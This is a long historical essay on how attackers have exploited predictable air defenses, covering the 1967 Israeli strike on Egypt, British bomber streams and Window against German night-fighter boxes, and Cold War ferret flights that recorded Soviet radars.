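# How adversaries have exploited predictable defenses and rigid military doctrine

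## What makes a defense predictable, and how an adversary uses it

A military defense is predictable to the extent that an opponent can tell in advance how it will respond: when its patrols will fly, what will make it switch on its radars, how many attackers it can handle at once, and how its commanders will interpret a given move. Adversaries have long exploited this knowledge, both on the ground and in the air. Many of the best-documented cases since 1940 come from air defense, probably because radar and missile crews have only minutes or seconds to act and so rely heavily on drill.

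The opening of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors is a compact example. In June 1967 Egypt expected any Israeli air strike to come at dawn. Its fighters patrolled the Sinai frontier from four in the morning, while other pilots sat in their cockpits at the ends of the runways. By 7:35 Israeli time on 5 June the last patrol had landed and nearly every pilot was at breakfast, in the account of the military historian Eric Hammel. The bombs fell at 7:45. Senior Egyptian officers usually reached their offices a quarter of an hour after that, according to Jones (1996), in *Israeli Air Superiority in the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, a student paper at the US Naval War College. Egypt lost more than 300 aircraft, nearly all of them on the ground. (Jones gives several totals, which don't agree, but all of them are above 300.)

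### From first detection to firing

In *Systems of Systems*, Mattes (2019) divides the work of an air defense into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. Mattes, a US Air Force intelligence officer, was writing for planners who he thought too often mistook a single missile launcher for the whole defense.

Surveillance starts with a radar echo, which may be only clutter from birds, weather or hills. Operators or software turn the echo into a track, a moving point they can follow, and label it friend, foe or unknown. Mattes notes that an operator can treat three tracks close together as three aircraft or as one, and that the choice affects how many weapons the defense commits. Next, in battle management, someone judges whether the track threatens whatever the defense protects, decides to engage, picks a weapon and gets confirmation from whoever holds the authority to fire.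 Under weapons control, the chosen unit finds the target with its own sensors, guides a weapon to it and checks the result. Each step involves a choice, and forces turn most of these choices into procedure.

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) battery is a unit of launchers and radars that fires guided missiles at aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes the American Patriot's radar, which can follow more than 100 potential targets, its launchers, which hold 4 to 16 missiles each depending on the type, and its control station, which usually has three operators and is the only part of the unit with people in it. An earlier Congressional Research Service brief also lists generators and an antenna mast. By Mattes's count, the Russian S-400 needs at least seven vehicles to operate, not counting fuel trucks or support crews.

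A fire-control radar tracks a target accurately enough to guide a missile or gun to it. Its beam is typically narrow and intense, which suits tracking an aircraft but makes finding one difficult, so a search radar with a wider sweep usually locates the target first. (Patriot's radar does both jobs with an electronically steered beam.) In some systems, the ground station tracks both the target and the missile and radios steering corrections. In others, the missile homes on radar energy reflected from the target, and the radar has to keep its beam there until impact. Both methods require the battery to transmit while it guides the missile, and an aircraft with a suitable receiver can detect the transmission.

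Fighters are the other main weapon. Under ground-controlled intercept, controllers on the ground watch radar and direct fighters to their targets by radio, so a pilot may follow instructions for most of a flight before seeing an enemy. Britain pioneered the method around London in the First World War. Air forces differ in how much they leave to the pilot. *Integrated air defense system*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, contrasts a centralized Soviet style, which Iraq copied, with a NATO practice that gives the pilot discretion over the final attack. If the contrast holds, an opponent facing the Soviet style has less to learn, because anyone who can predict a controller's decisions can predict what every fighter under that controller will do.

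### Four kinds of regularity

A regularity is any response, limit or habit that an adversary can predict. The simplest is a limit on capacity. A Patriot radar may track a hundred targets, but a launcher with four missiles is empty after four shots. Saturation means presenting more targets at once than a defense can engage, and it works even when the crew understands what the enemy is doing.

Money can also be the limit. Analysts at MITRE (2024), an American research organization, judged that the coalition defending Red Sea shipping against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had largely succeeded but had used expensive interceptors against cheap weapons. They thought no coalition would want to make that trade against China or Russia.

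A defense is also predictable when a stimulus reliably triggers a response. For example, fighters take off when an unknown track crosses a line on the map, or a battery turns on its fire-control radar when aircraft come within range. If the stimulus is easy to fake, the adversary can produce the response at will, as Israel did in 1982 with decoys that led Syrian missile batteries to reveal themselves. Defenders can also learn not to respond. In Hammel's account, Egyptian radar operators in 1967 watched a formation of Israeli jets fly out over the Mediterranean every morning, noted it, and saw no reason to alert headquarters.

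Rules about when to fight or hold back differ from other regularities because a superior sets them in advance and the crew may disagree with them. NATO forces use three standard weapon control orders. Under "weapons free" a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly; under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile; under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. U.S. Air Force doctrine preserves the right of self-defense under all such rules, but special instructions determine whether a unit may also fire to defend others. An enemy who knew those instructions would know whether an attack on one unit was likely to draw fire from its neighbor.

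Habits of route and timing often develop without anyone planning them. They result from daylight, fuel, meals, shift changes and the shortage of good roads, and an opponent can learn them by watching. Egypt had good reason to fly patrols at dawn, when a surprise attack seemed most likely, but the patrols ended at a predictable time, which Israeli planners could exploit.

These kinds of predictability often overlap. A patrol schedule is a habit, but it may also reflect a capacity limit, such as too few aircraft to patrol all day. A rule against firing on unidentified aircraft can trigger a call to headquarters that always takes the same few minutes.

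### Observing, modeling, provoking, exploiting

An adversary who exploits a predictable defense follows roughly the same steps each time. It observes or probes the defense, forms a model of how the defense responds, supplies the stimulus or waits for the habitual moment, and exploits what follows. The model can be as simple as "The patrols are down by 7:35." Probing means provoking a defense to learn how it responds. It reveals things that watching can't, such as which radars come on under threat and how fast, but it takes more effort and may alert the defender.

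An episode from 1967 shows the whole sequence. In the days before the war, Hammel writes, Israeli jets made several feints toward the south, and Egypt responded by moving twenty of its better fighters to Hurghada, a base on the Red Sea. When Israel attacked, the twenty took off, circled, and flew north to help. Israeli fighters shot down four of them near the Suez Canal. The rest were low on fuel, and every runway within reach was full of craters. Most crashed or suffered serious damage on landing.

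The morning flight over the Mediterranean is an odder case because the attacker created the pattern. By this account, Israeli aircraft flew out each morning for two years, dropped below radar coverage and went home, until the Egyptians stopped paying attention. On 5 June they flew out and dropped below coverage as usual, and the attack followed. In Jones's version, the routine flight itself turned south to bomb the airfields. In Hammel's, the familiar jets vanished from radar at 7:45, just as the bombs landed, which would make them cover for other aircraft already over their targets.

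There is good evidence that the timing of the Israeli attack helped, but the evidence for the two-year deception is weaker. Jones cites an earlier book by Hammel for the two years of morning flights, so the two accounts count as one source. The declassified text of a 1967 CIA intelligence memorandum, *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces*, has nothing about a rehearsed morning flight, though it mentions that some of the planes went out over the sea first. The CIA's analysts thought that attacking well after dawn had helped the surprise. They also listed many causes that have little to do with routine: the Israelis flew at perhaps 150 to 500 feet, through gaps in the radar coverage and from unexpected directions, against weak anti-aircraft guns, and they found aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip in the open. An air force that had dispersed and sheltered its planes would have lost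 fewer of them at any hour.

The sequence can fail, most obviously between the model and the stimulus, because the model describes only how the defense behaved when the attacker observed it. If the defender has since changed the schedule, or has noticed the probes and begun to fake its reactions, the attacker flies into a response it did not plan for.

### Why forces accept regularity

Competent forces let themselves become predictable largely because it makes them faster. A Patriot launcher can be ready to fire in less than nine seconds, and a crew that had to work out from scratch what to do with each track would lose that advantage. Predictability also helps forces coordinate. Mattes points out that integration keeps a fighter, a long-range battery and a short-range battery from all attacking the same intruder while others go free. This works only if each of them behaves as the others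 expect.

Fixed corridors, set altitudes and identification drills exist largely to prevent friendly fire, but each is also a pattern that an enemy can study. On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, during the American war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground battery.

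An enemy might try to cause such confusion. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three pilots told Iranian state television in June that their raid into Kuwait had caused the mistake. This is only their claim, and the dates don't fit well. The pilots spoke of the second day of the war, but the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of the third.

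Procedure also lets a few people run a lot of equipment. U.S. Air Forces Central describes Patriot's control station as a shelter on a five-ton truck with a crew of three. An army can fill hundreds of these positions with people who have practiced the same sequence several hundred times, but it can't find that many who understand radar deeply enough to improvise well.

Doctrine, the taught and expected way in which a force fights, helps commanders in roughly the way drill helps crews. Jones describes it as distilled experience that helps a commander find the right course under pressure. The Israeli strike he examines supports this, since it succeeded with a highly regular plan. According to Hammel, a wave of aircraft arrived every ten minutes and spent seven minutes over each target, leaving a three-minute gap to allow for navigational errors. Ground crews had rehearsed until they could rearm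 and refuel a jet in about eight minutes. The three-minute gaps were the Egyptians' only chance to get airborne. Over the first 80 minutes, eight pairs of fighters tried, and none reached the end of a runway.

An Egyptian officer could in principle have worked out from the first three waves when the fourth would arrive, but nobody had the time, and communications were breaking down. A regular pattern is dangerous when the other side has long enough to learn it and the means to act on it, and Egypt had shown its dawn routine for far longer than 80 minutes.

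### Machine, crew and commander

Machines, crews and commanders are predictable in different ways. A machine may run on hand-coded logic, which means it follows rules that people wrote. Every copy with the same software then responds in the same way, so what an adversary learns from one applies to the rest until someone changes the code. (Some newer machines acquire their rules by training instead, and may have no written rule to find.) A crew following procedure is less uniform, since its members get tired, cut corners and sometimes notice that something is wrong. A commander following doctrine responds over hours or days to information that others have assembled, and an adversary can often study the doctrine in published manuals long before a war. In most of the well-documented cases since 1940, the adversary predicted a crew or a commander, and the machine mattered mainly because of its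 limits.

In the Patriot missile system's semiautomatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service, the computer classifies each track, queries it for a friendly identification signal and recommends what to do, and a human operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system does everything. The Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the capability remains. But if an operator accepts every recommendation, semiautomatic mode works almost the same way, and an adversary trying to predict what the battery will do would learn more from studying the software than from studying the operator.

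Mattes expects automation to reduce what an attacker can gain by targeting the people in a modern defense. In a version of his paper for Air & Space Forces Magazine, he contrasts current systems with those of Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, most of which had few means of communication and gave each unit a static role. A modern battery that loses its headquarters can contact the next level up. This makes the defense more resilient by helping orders get through, but a defense that is very hard to break up can still respond the same way to the same provocation. Mattes lists plans and tactical procedures among the things a defense depends on, and acknowledges that data sharing goes only as far as commanders are willing to delegate roles and decisions.

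## British bomber streams against German night-fighter boxes, 1940 to 1943

Early in the Second World War, bad weather was a greater danger than German defenses to British crews bombing Germany at night. The Germans placed guns and searchlights around the most important targets and aimed them with sound locators, and their few night fighters had to find bombers unaided. *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing*, part of Britain's official history of the air war, describes the system that replaced these defenses after Germany conquered France and the Low Countries in June 1940. Radars along the coast from Denmark to France gave early warning. A belt of ground-controlled intercept stations ran through Denmark and Holland and down Germany's western frontier, and much of the belt was working by the end of 1941. The Allies called it the Kammhuber Line, after Josef Kammhuber, the officer who built it.

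### Inside a box

The line consisted of boxes, zones about 32 km from north to south and 20 km from east to west. MiGFlug's *Germany’s Radar Wall Against the Night Bombers*, a page on an aviation enthusiasts' site, lists each box's equipment: a Freya radar with a range of about 100 km, two Würzburg radars with a range of about 30 km, searchlights, a night fighter and a second fighter in reserve. The Freya detected a bomber approaching the box. One Würzburg then tracked the bomber while the other tracked the German fighter, and both crews sent their readings to a control center. There, according to *War and social upheaval*, an amateur history site, staff projected the two aircraft as colored dots onto a screen. A controller radioed headings to the pilot until the fighter was about two miles from the bomber. The pilot then searched by eye or, later in the war, with the fighter's own radar.

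Each interception therefore needed both Würzburgs, so a controller who sent up the reserve fighter had no radar left to track it. This is probably why some accounts give a box two fighters, while a map on the blog Weapons and Warfare shows each station controlling only one at a time. A bomber flying directly over the station at 300 km/h stayed within Würzburg range for 60 km, or twelve minutes. The controller had to bring the two aircraft together in that time, then find the next bomber.

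The German night-fighter boxes worked well enough against the raids that the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command was flying in 1941. Crews largely plotted their own routes, and a raid could take hours to pass. The bombers entered many different boxes, often one at a time, which the controllers could handle. British analysts estimated that night fighters destroyed about 1 percent of bomber sorties (single flights by one aircraft) at the beginning of 1942 and more than 3.5 percent by that summer.

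A bomber crewman's tour was thirty operations. *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing* points out that even if total losses were only 7 percent per operation, about ten men in a hundred would finish. Experienced crews would soon be gone, and the loss rate would probably rise further.

### How the British found the limit

British intelligence knew by the start of 1942 that the Germans were controlling their night fighters from the ground, and worked out the method over the following months. At the end of February a raiding party captured parts of a Würzburg radar at Bruneval, on the French coast. Sir Arthur Harris, who had just taken over Bomber Command, later said the picture was almost complete by May. *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing* calls this optimistic, since in August the British still didn't know whether radar controlled the German searchlights, and in 1943 they were unsure whether the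 small Würzburg directed fighters or guns. But to exploit the defense, they only needed to know that a box could handle very few bombers at once.

The Operational Research Section, a group of scientists attached to Bomber Command in September 1941, studied the problem through loss records. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how they compared raids on similar targets in similar weather and found strong signs that concentrated forces lost fewer aircraft. They developed a theory to explain this and recommended that bombers arrive over a target at a rate of at least 50 an hour on dark nights and 80 an hour under a high moon. The staff ordered raids at this density "with some trepidation." By the end of the war, bombers were arriving at ten times that density.

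The scientists also studied the route. *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command*, a web archive of the section's papers by Kelly's History, lists a May 1942 report on how concentration in space along the route affected losses. Concentration along the route mattered more against the fighter boxes than concentration over the target, because the bombers had to cross the boxes before they reached most targets. A force that crossed together could get most of its aircraft past while the controllers were busy with a few. This became known as the bomber stream, a loose mass of aircraft that followed one route on one timetable without pilots having to hold position relative to one another in the dark.

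Crews could not have followed such a timetable with the navigation methods of 1941. Gee, a radio aid, made it practical. A master station and a "slave" station in England transmitted pulses together, and the navigator measured the difference between their arrival times. That difference placed the aircraft somewhere along a line printed on a special map. A second slave station gave him another line, and the aircraft was where the two crossed. Gee had a range of about 300 miles. The Air Staff had held Gee back until there were enough sets, and about 200 bombers carried one by February 1942, according to an RAF history hosted by ibiblio.

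Gee was a disappointment as a bombing aid. On 22 April 1942 eighty aircraft attacked Cologne using Gee alone, and the few useful photographs suggested that the bombs had fallen five to ten miles from the city. Flying in a stream required much less accuracy than bombing. A bomber eight or ten kilometers off its route would miss a factory, but it could still be in the same 32 km box as the rest of the force, and its crew knew their position accurately enough to arrive on time.

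### The capacity calculation and the price in collisions

Concentrating the bombers could greatly reduce the number of interceptions the defense could attempt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each box can attempt six interceptions an hour. If a raid spreads across 20 boxes and takes five hours to pass, the defense can make 6 × 20 × 5 = 600 attempts. If the same bombers pass through four boxes in an hour and a half, it can make 6 × 4 × 1.5 = 36. The German pilots and radar crews are equally good in both cases, but in the second, sixteen boxes have no bombers to intercept and the other four have too little time to make up the difference.

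A larger stream also reduces the share of bombers that the fighters can try to intercept. With 36 attempts available, they could try to intercept 18 percent of a stream of 200 bombers, but only 3.6 percent of a stream of 1,000. If the 200 bombers instead spread evenly over 20 boxes and five hours, two would enter each box every hour, and the fighters could try to intercept them all. Harris reasoned the same way after his first large raids, writing that German night fighters would "bag their quota, within limits, whatever the size of force," so a larger force should lose a smaller share of its aircraft.

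Not every interception attempt destroyed a bomber. The real number of attempts would also have been higher, because the stream had to fly home and in places crossed several boxes in a row. But this was also true of scattered bombers, so concentrating them still gave an advantage.

The analysts had to weigh this against the risk that bombers packed together in the dark would collide or drop bombs on each other. When Harris planned to send 1,000 aircraft over Cologne, he asked the Operational Research Section for an immediate estimate of these risks at a density of 1,000 aircraft an hour. According to the Air Ministry study, the section estimated no more than one collision an hour and about five aircraft hit by falling bombs.

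The analysts had almost no data, because Bomber Command had until then recorded only one case of damage from another aircraft's bomb and no collisions. They calculated the risk from falling bombs directly, as the chance that an aircraft and a bomb would be in the same place at the same time. They estimated the collision risk from the absence of recorded collisions. Collisions increase with the square of density, because twice as many aircraft in the same space make about four times as many pairs that could collide. To use invented figures, if raids at 100 aircraft an hour had gone 100 hours without a collision, the rate was probably not much more than one per 100 hours. Ten times the density would raise it a hundredfold, to about one an hour.

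At one collision an hour, a ninety-minute raid would have one or two collisions, destroying at most three or four aircraft out of a thousand. The stream was worth flying if it saved more than that from fighters and guns. The estimate held up fairly well. The Air Ministry study gives one aircraft lost to collision at Cologne, while *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing* gives two lost over the city and two more in a collision over England. Harris ordered his crews to fly closer together. Later work put collision losses at no more than 0.25 percent of sorties, even in the denser streams of 1944, and losses from falling bombs at no more than 0.1 percent.

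429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* supports the same conclusion. From July 1942 to the end of the war, it attributes 2,278 night losses to fighters, 1,345 to flak (anti-aircraft fire) and 112 to non-enemy causes, mainly collisions. But another 2,072 losses have no known cause, and these may include collisions over Germany that killed both crews and left no witnesses to report them.

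### Cologne, 30/31 May 1942

Harris usually had about 420 bombers available for operations. To reach a thousand, he also committed his training units, including instructors whose loss would have crippled the force for months. The plan was for 1,046 aircraft to bomb Cologne in three waves within ninety minutes, under an almost full moon. The raid destroyed about 600 acres of the city. *The Thousand-Bomber Raid, Cologne*, an entry in a day-by-day record of Bomber Command, reports between 469 and 486 deaths on the ground and more than 45,000 people bombed out of their homes.

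Forty bombers, 3.8 percent of the force, failed to return. The day-by-day record lists 41 lost out of 1,047, including one that crashed into the sea, and the German communiqué on Calvin University's site claimed 37. A British newspaper report in the IBCC Digital Archive's *Cologne operation* described the few German fighters as keeping their distance, but the analysts found that the fighter effort had been larger than usual. From crews' reports, they attributed sixteen losses over Cologne to flak, four to fighters and two to collision. They thought that away from the city, fighters had probably shot down twice as many bombers as flak had. If fighters and flak account for the other eighteen losses, fighters destroyed about sixteen bombers in all, or 1.5 percent of the force.

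*The Crisis of Strategic Bombing* supplies several loss rates for comparison:

| Night attacks | Sorties | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Main German targets, August to October 1941 | not given | 3.2% |
| Western Germany under a moon without cloud, June 1941 to March 1942 | not given | 4.6% |
| Cologne, August 1941 to April 1942 | 1,364 | 3.5% |
| Cologne, 30/31 May 1942 | 1,046 | 3.8% |
| Essen, 1/2 June 1942 | 956 | 3.2% |
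| Bremen, 25/26 June 1942 (Bomber Command's own force) | 904 | 4.9% |
| Main German targets, August to October 1942 | not given | 5.3% |

Whether the stream succeeded at Cologne depends on which earlier raids it is compared with. The force lost slightly more aircraft per sortie than earlier raids on the city, but those crews had mostly flown in worse visibility, which also hid them from fighters. The 4.6 percent loss rate for moonlit, cloudless nights is a fairer comparison. At that rate, a force of this size would have lost 48 aircraft, eight more than it did, though chance alone could produce a difference that large in a single night.

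The first wave lost 4.8 percent of its bombers, the second 4.1 percent and the third, which was the most tightly packed, 1.9 percent. The number of bombers lost per minute over the city stayed about the same throughout. This is consistent with saturation, in which the defenders destroy bombers at a fixed rate, so each crew is safer when more bombers pass per minute. However, the third wave consisted of four-engined bombers, which might have been harder to shoot down.

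The raid on Essen two nights later suggests that the time of arrival mattered more than the type of aircraft. The four-engined bombers went in early, and this time they did worse, losing 4.6 percent against 2.6 percent for the twin-engined aircraft. The first bombers could have weakened the defenses at Cologne by hitting guns and filling the sky with smoke, but this is a less likely explanation for Essen, where most of the bombs missed the city. Flak caused most of the known losses over Cologne, so the pattern of losses is better evidence that the raids saturated the guns than that they saturated the fighter boxes.

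Bremen, the third of these raids, shows what happened to crews who drifted away from the stream. The wind changed without warning, cloud hid the ground, and most of the training crews had no Gee. One training group lost 11 percent of its older Wellington bombers and 12.5 percent of its Whitleys, most of them flown by pupils, while the rest of the force lost 3.2 percent. The pupils' inexperience and old aircraft must have contributed. But at Cologne, in clear weather, the same group had sent 49 aircraft with pupil pilots and lost only one, so getting lost was probably a major cause of its heavy losses at Bremen. Some crews ran out of fuel, and others flew alone through areas where the defenders could concentrate on a single aircraft.

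Harris had increased the size and density of the force together, so it is impossible to separate their effects in these raids. The official history calls the raids' evidence on losses somewhat inconclusive. According to the Air Ministry study, the scientists "proved conclusively" soon afterward that concentration in space and time reduced losses, above all on dark nights. The study draws heavily on the research sections' accounts of their own work, so some skepticism is reasonable. Still, an analysis of navigators' logs from the autumn of 1942, which recorded where crews had actually flown, also found that the risk of interception rose as concentration fell. The stream probably reduced losses to fighters, though nobody can say by how much at Cologne.

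### More boxes, then Window

Despite the stream, losses remained above their 1941 level. On the main German targets, the share of bombers missing rose from 3.2 percent in the autumn of 1941 to 5.3 percent a year later, and the share that were attacked by fighters but returned roughly doubled. Germany built boxes throughout 1942, until British crews could hardly cross the frontier without entering one. It also fitted more of its night fighters with radar and improved the radar control of its guns.

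Adding boxes had limited effect against a stream. In the illustrative example, doubling the boxes on the stream's path from four to eight raises the number of interception attempts from 36 to 72, still few against a thousand bombers. Boxes elsewhere on the line add nothing, because their fighters are in the wrong place. The Germans needed a way to bring fighters from many boxes to the stream. They began to link their radars so that a controller could follow a raid across the country, but until the summer of 1943 the boxes remained central to the defense.

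Britain could already disrupt some German radars with Window, bundles of metal-coated paper strips that produced false echoes when dropped. The Chiefs of Staff approved its use in April 1942, but Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then suggested that it might also disable the radar on Britain's own night fighters. Germany could copy the strips as soon as it found some on the ground. The British therefore delayed using Window, and Bomber Command first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943.

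Window, the foil strips dropped by aircraft, severely disrupted the boxes because a Würzburg crew had to follow one echo out of many. According to *Kammhuber Line*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), each packet of strips looked like a bomber on the German displays. A few aircraft dropping foil could therefore imitate a whole stream entering a box, and the controller would send his fighter into empty sky. Window could overload the boxes as the bomber stream had, but with far fewer aircraft, much as cheap drones can occupy a defense today.

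Historians and participants disagree about the delay in using Window. *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing* treats its success at Hamburg as a serious indictment of those who had withheld it for more than a year while casualties mounted. Kammhuber thought the British had timed it exactly right. According to Weapons and Warfare, he believed after the war that German industry could probably have built large numbers of radars immune to Window if the British had used the strips earlier, but that by July 1943 it was too busy with other work, including the V-2 rocket. He may be right about German industry, but he leaves out the crews whom Window would have saved in the meantime, and Britain could not have known in 1942 how busy German factories would be a year later.

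### How the stream became predictable

With their precise tracking gone, the Germans stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber. They sent fighters to the target city, where pilots could see bombers against the searchlights and fires. A German airman quoted in a Canadian official history described how his crew caught a British Stirling over Berlin this way. They saw its silhouette about a thousand meters below, lit by the raid, and dived on it like a day fighter, though they had never attacked from above before.

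Bomber Command responded by concentrating its bombers further. In the summer of 1943 it was planning for about ten aircraft a minute over the target, and on the scientists' advice it raised this to thirty. The scientists had found that raids lasting more than 35 minutes lost a larger share of their aircraft, and that bombers at the rear were in more danger than those at the front. Both findings make sense if German fighters needed about half an hour to identify the target and reach it.

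By early 1944 the fighters were also finding the stream on its way to the target and hunting inside it. The features that had defeated the boxes now helped the fighters, because the bombers still followed one route to one target, and a pilot who found one bomber knew that hundreds more were close by, flying the same way. The stream was also growing. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961) gives the daily average of bombers with crews ready to fly as just over 500 at the start of 1943 and 974 in March 1944. More bombers had made each crew safer when the number of interceptions was fixed, but that limit no longer applied once a fighter could stay in the stream and attack one bomber after another.

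Leading British crews dropped flares and other markers along the route to keep the bomber stream together, but the scientists came to believe that these helped the Germans more than the bombers. One bomber group encouraged its gunners to fire first at suspected fighters, and the analysts found that this increased the risk of fighter attack. A growing number of bombers were also returning with damage from other bombers' guns.

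Some officers now doubted the whole principle of concentration. The scientists defended it, arguing that ground-controlled fighters would shoot down about as many bombers from a scattered force as the free-ranging fighters were already shooting down. Bomber Command had to avoid both the scattered raids of 1941, which suited the boxes, and the single long stream, which suited the free-ranging fighters. The scientists proposed splitting the force into several small, compact streams with different targets, or at least sending it to one target by two widely separated routes. They also wanted more diversions and jamming, and an end to route markers.

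The Air Ministry study shows why the change took so long. The analysts had worried about "stereotyped" attacks for some time and had written a memorandum about them, but headquarters wanted proof that the old tactics no longer worked, and the analysts were slow to supply it. After each raid they mapped the bombers' routes, the interceptions and the losses. They also studied intercepted German radio traffic, which revealed where the fighter units had flown, but they didn't add those movements to the same map until early 1944. The study concludes that they would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if they had combined the two earlier.

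Harris ordered the new tactics early in 1944, after several costly raids. In March the command returned to the old pattern for attacks on Berlin and Nuremberg and again suffered heavy losses. The loss rate on its other raids fell steadily.

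## Ferret flights and air-launched decoys, from the Cold War to the 1991 Gulf War and after

British scientists worked out the limits of the German night-fighter boxes largely from their own side's losses. After 1945 the United States wanted to know as much about Soviet air defenses, but the two countries weren't at war, so it had no loss records to study. Instead, it sent aircraft to the Soviet border to record the radars there, on missions that crews called ferret flights. American and Israeli engineers later built decoys, cheap objects that a sensor or its operator would mistake for a real threat, which could provoke the same kinds of radar with nobody on board.

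### What a radar recording contains

Electronic intelligence is what analysts learn by recording radar and other non-communication signals. The most basic item is the radar's frequency, which anyone must know to jam the radar or warn pilots about it. The interval between pulses is also useful because it limits the range of a simple radar, which waits for an echo before it transmits again. In one thousandth of a second, for example, a pulse can reach a target 150 km away and return.

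Bearings taken from several points along a flight give a radar's location. If the beam stops sweeping and stays on the aircraft, the radar has probably changed from searching to tracking. With enough recordings, analysts can work out which radars switch on first when an aircraft approaches, which follow, and how long each step takes.

A signal can even identify the weapon that emits it. In March 1964 Soviet fighters shot down an American RB-66 reconnaissance aircraft that had strayed into East Germany. *Maybe You Had to Be There*, Peterson's declassified history written at the U.S. National Security Agency, describes how listening stations recorded one fighter's radar in its firing mode. Only the MiG-19 had that radar, so analysts knew which type of fighter had attacked.

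Analysts can get some of this information without provoking anyone. Early-warning radars transmit much of the time. Their signals don't reach far past the horizon, but an aircraft at 10,000 meters can pick them up from about 400 km away. The aircraft can usually detect the radar before the radar detects it, because the radar relies on an echo, which weakens on the way out and again on the way back.

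Fire-control radars are harder to record because crews can leave them off until they have a target, so someone has to fly close enough to look like one. The radio commands that steer a missile are harder still to record, because the battery transmits them only after launch. An analyst needs a target that the battery will fire at to record them.

### Flights along the Soviet border

By 1947, the U.S. Air Force was flying ferret missions with B-29 and B-17 bombers fitted with radar receivers. A Navy memorandum from that year, which Peterson quotes, describes flights that came within 15 or 20 miles of foreign coasts under the pretense of weather research. Officers warned the volunteer crews that if they were captured, efforts to get them home would probably fail.

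The Navy had little equipment left for such work. A year after the war, 70 percent of its electronic gear no longer worked, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1992). Peterson writes that the Navy sent two technicians in civilian clothes to New York surplus stores with large amounts of cash to buy back receivers it had sold. It put the equipment into patrol aircraft, including four-engined Privateers.

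On 8 April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down a Privateer with ten men aboard over the Baltic Sea. The Soviet government claimed that the aircraft had exchanged fire with the fighters, but the only weapon on board was an officer's pistol. Twenty-nine American aircraft searched for ten days and found no survivors.

The loss of an Air Force RB-47 on 1 July 1960 shows more of what a mission could reveal. The aircraft took off from England, flew up the Norwegian coast and turned southeast over the Barents Sea, parallel to the Soviet shore. Soviet radar operators began tracking it forty minutes before the attack, when it was more than 100 nautical miles out to sea. Fighters took off sixteen minutes after the tracking began. The pilot who probably made the attack had trouble hearing his controller and used another fighter to relay messages. Four of the six Americans died, and the Soviets imprisoned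 the other two until January 1961.

The United States knew this sequence because its stations had intercepted the Soviet tracking reports, and Norwegian stations had recorded the pilots' radio conversations. Even a flight that ended this badly let listeners hundreds of kilometers away record much of the defense's response, including when and how it passed a target from radar operators to controllers to pilots.

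*The Early Overflights*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, points out that flights outside the border were legal, while flying over Soviet territory in peacetime was close to an act of war. The Soviets often attacked aircraft on both kinds of flight. Peterson counts thirteen American reconnaissance aircraft shot down by the Soviets between 1950 and 1964, including the U-2 that Gary Powers flew deep into the country. NSA's *Dedication and Sacrifice* puts the total at more than forty for Europe and the Pacific from 1945 to 1977.

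It is hard to judge from outside whether the information justified these losses, but the Air Force considered the question in 1958, when it suspended its flights that intercepted radio communications and ordered an evaluation. The evaluation found that the aircraft collected far more than ground stations could, and the flights resumed.

### Silence, reserve modes and false signals

Defenders who know that the enemy is listening can keep their radars off. Emission control is the set of rules on when a unit may switch on its radars and radios. Keeping a radar off prevents the enemy from recording its signal, but its crew sees nothing and gets less practice. As a compromise, defenders can follow the intruder with search radars that the enemy already knows about and keep their fire-control radars off.

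Defenders can also hold back part of what a radar can do. Suppose a radar can use ten frequencies, but its crews use only three in peacetime. An enemy who builds jammers from peacetime recordings will prepare for those three and may meet the other seven on the first day of a war. But crews know these reserve modes less well, and engineers have fewer chances to find faults in them.

Defenders can also transmit false signals. On 2 September 1958, Soviet fighters shot down an American C-130 that had crossed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia, killing all seventeen men on board. Goodfellow Air Force Base's *Peeling the onion layers*, a review of a book by the journalist William Burrows, repeats his claim that a Soviet navigation beacon imitated a legitimate one at Van in Turkey and lured the crew over the border. If so, the Soviets exploited American crews' predictable reliance on the beacon.

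Peterson thinks the crossing was probably accidental, but a crew lured by a false beacon would also have crossed by accident. He notes that the aircraft "mysteriously" turned due east eight minutes before the attack. Either a false beacon or an ordinary navigation error would explain the turn.

Before this loss, the United States had no formal plan for warning reconnaissance crews in flight, although its listening stations could sometimes follow the Soviet reaction as it happened. By mid-1963 it had a worldwide warning program. Its designers had to consider that the Soviets might detect the warnings and send fake ones to scare flights away. The RB-66 was lost in 1964, after the program began, but its three crew members survived. According to Peterson, Soviet weapons killed no more American airmen on reconnaissance missions against the Soviet Union or its European allies.

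### United Effort, 1966

Over North Vietnam, the Americans needed the signals that a missile battery transmitted only after launch. On 24 July 1965, an American electronic reconnaissance plane detected the radar of an SA-2, a Soviet-made surface-to-air missile, west of Hanoi. It was the second detection in two days, according to Nalty's *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, an Air Force history. This time the battery destroyed an F-4 fighter. The detection showed that a battery was active, but the Americans still didn't know enough about how the ground station steered the missile or what triggered its fuze.

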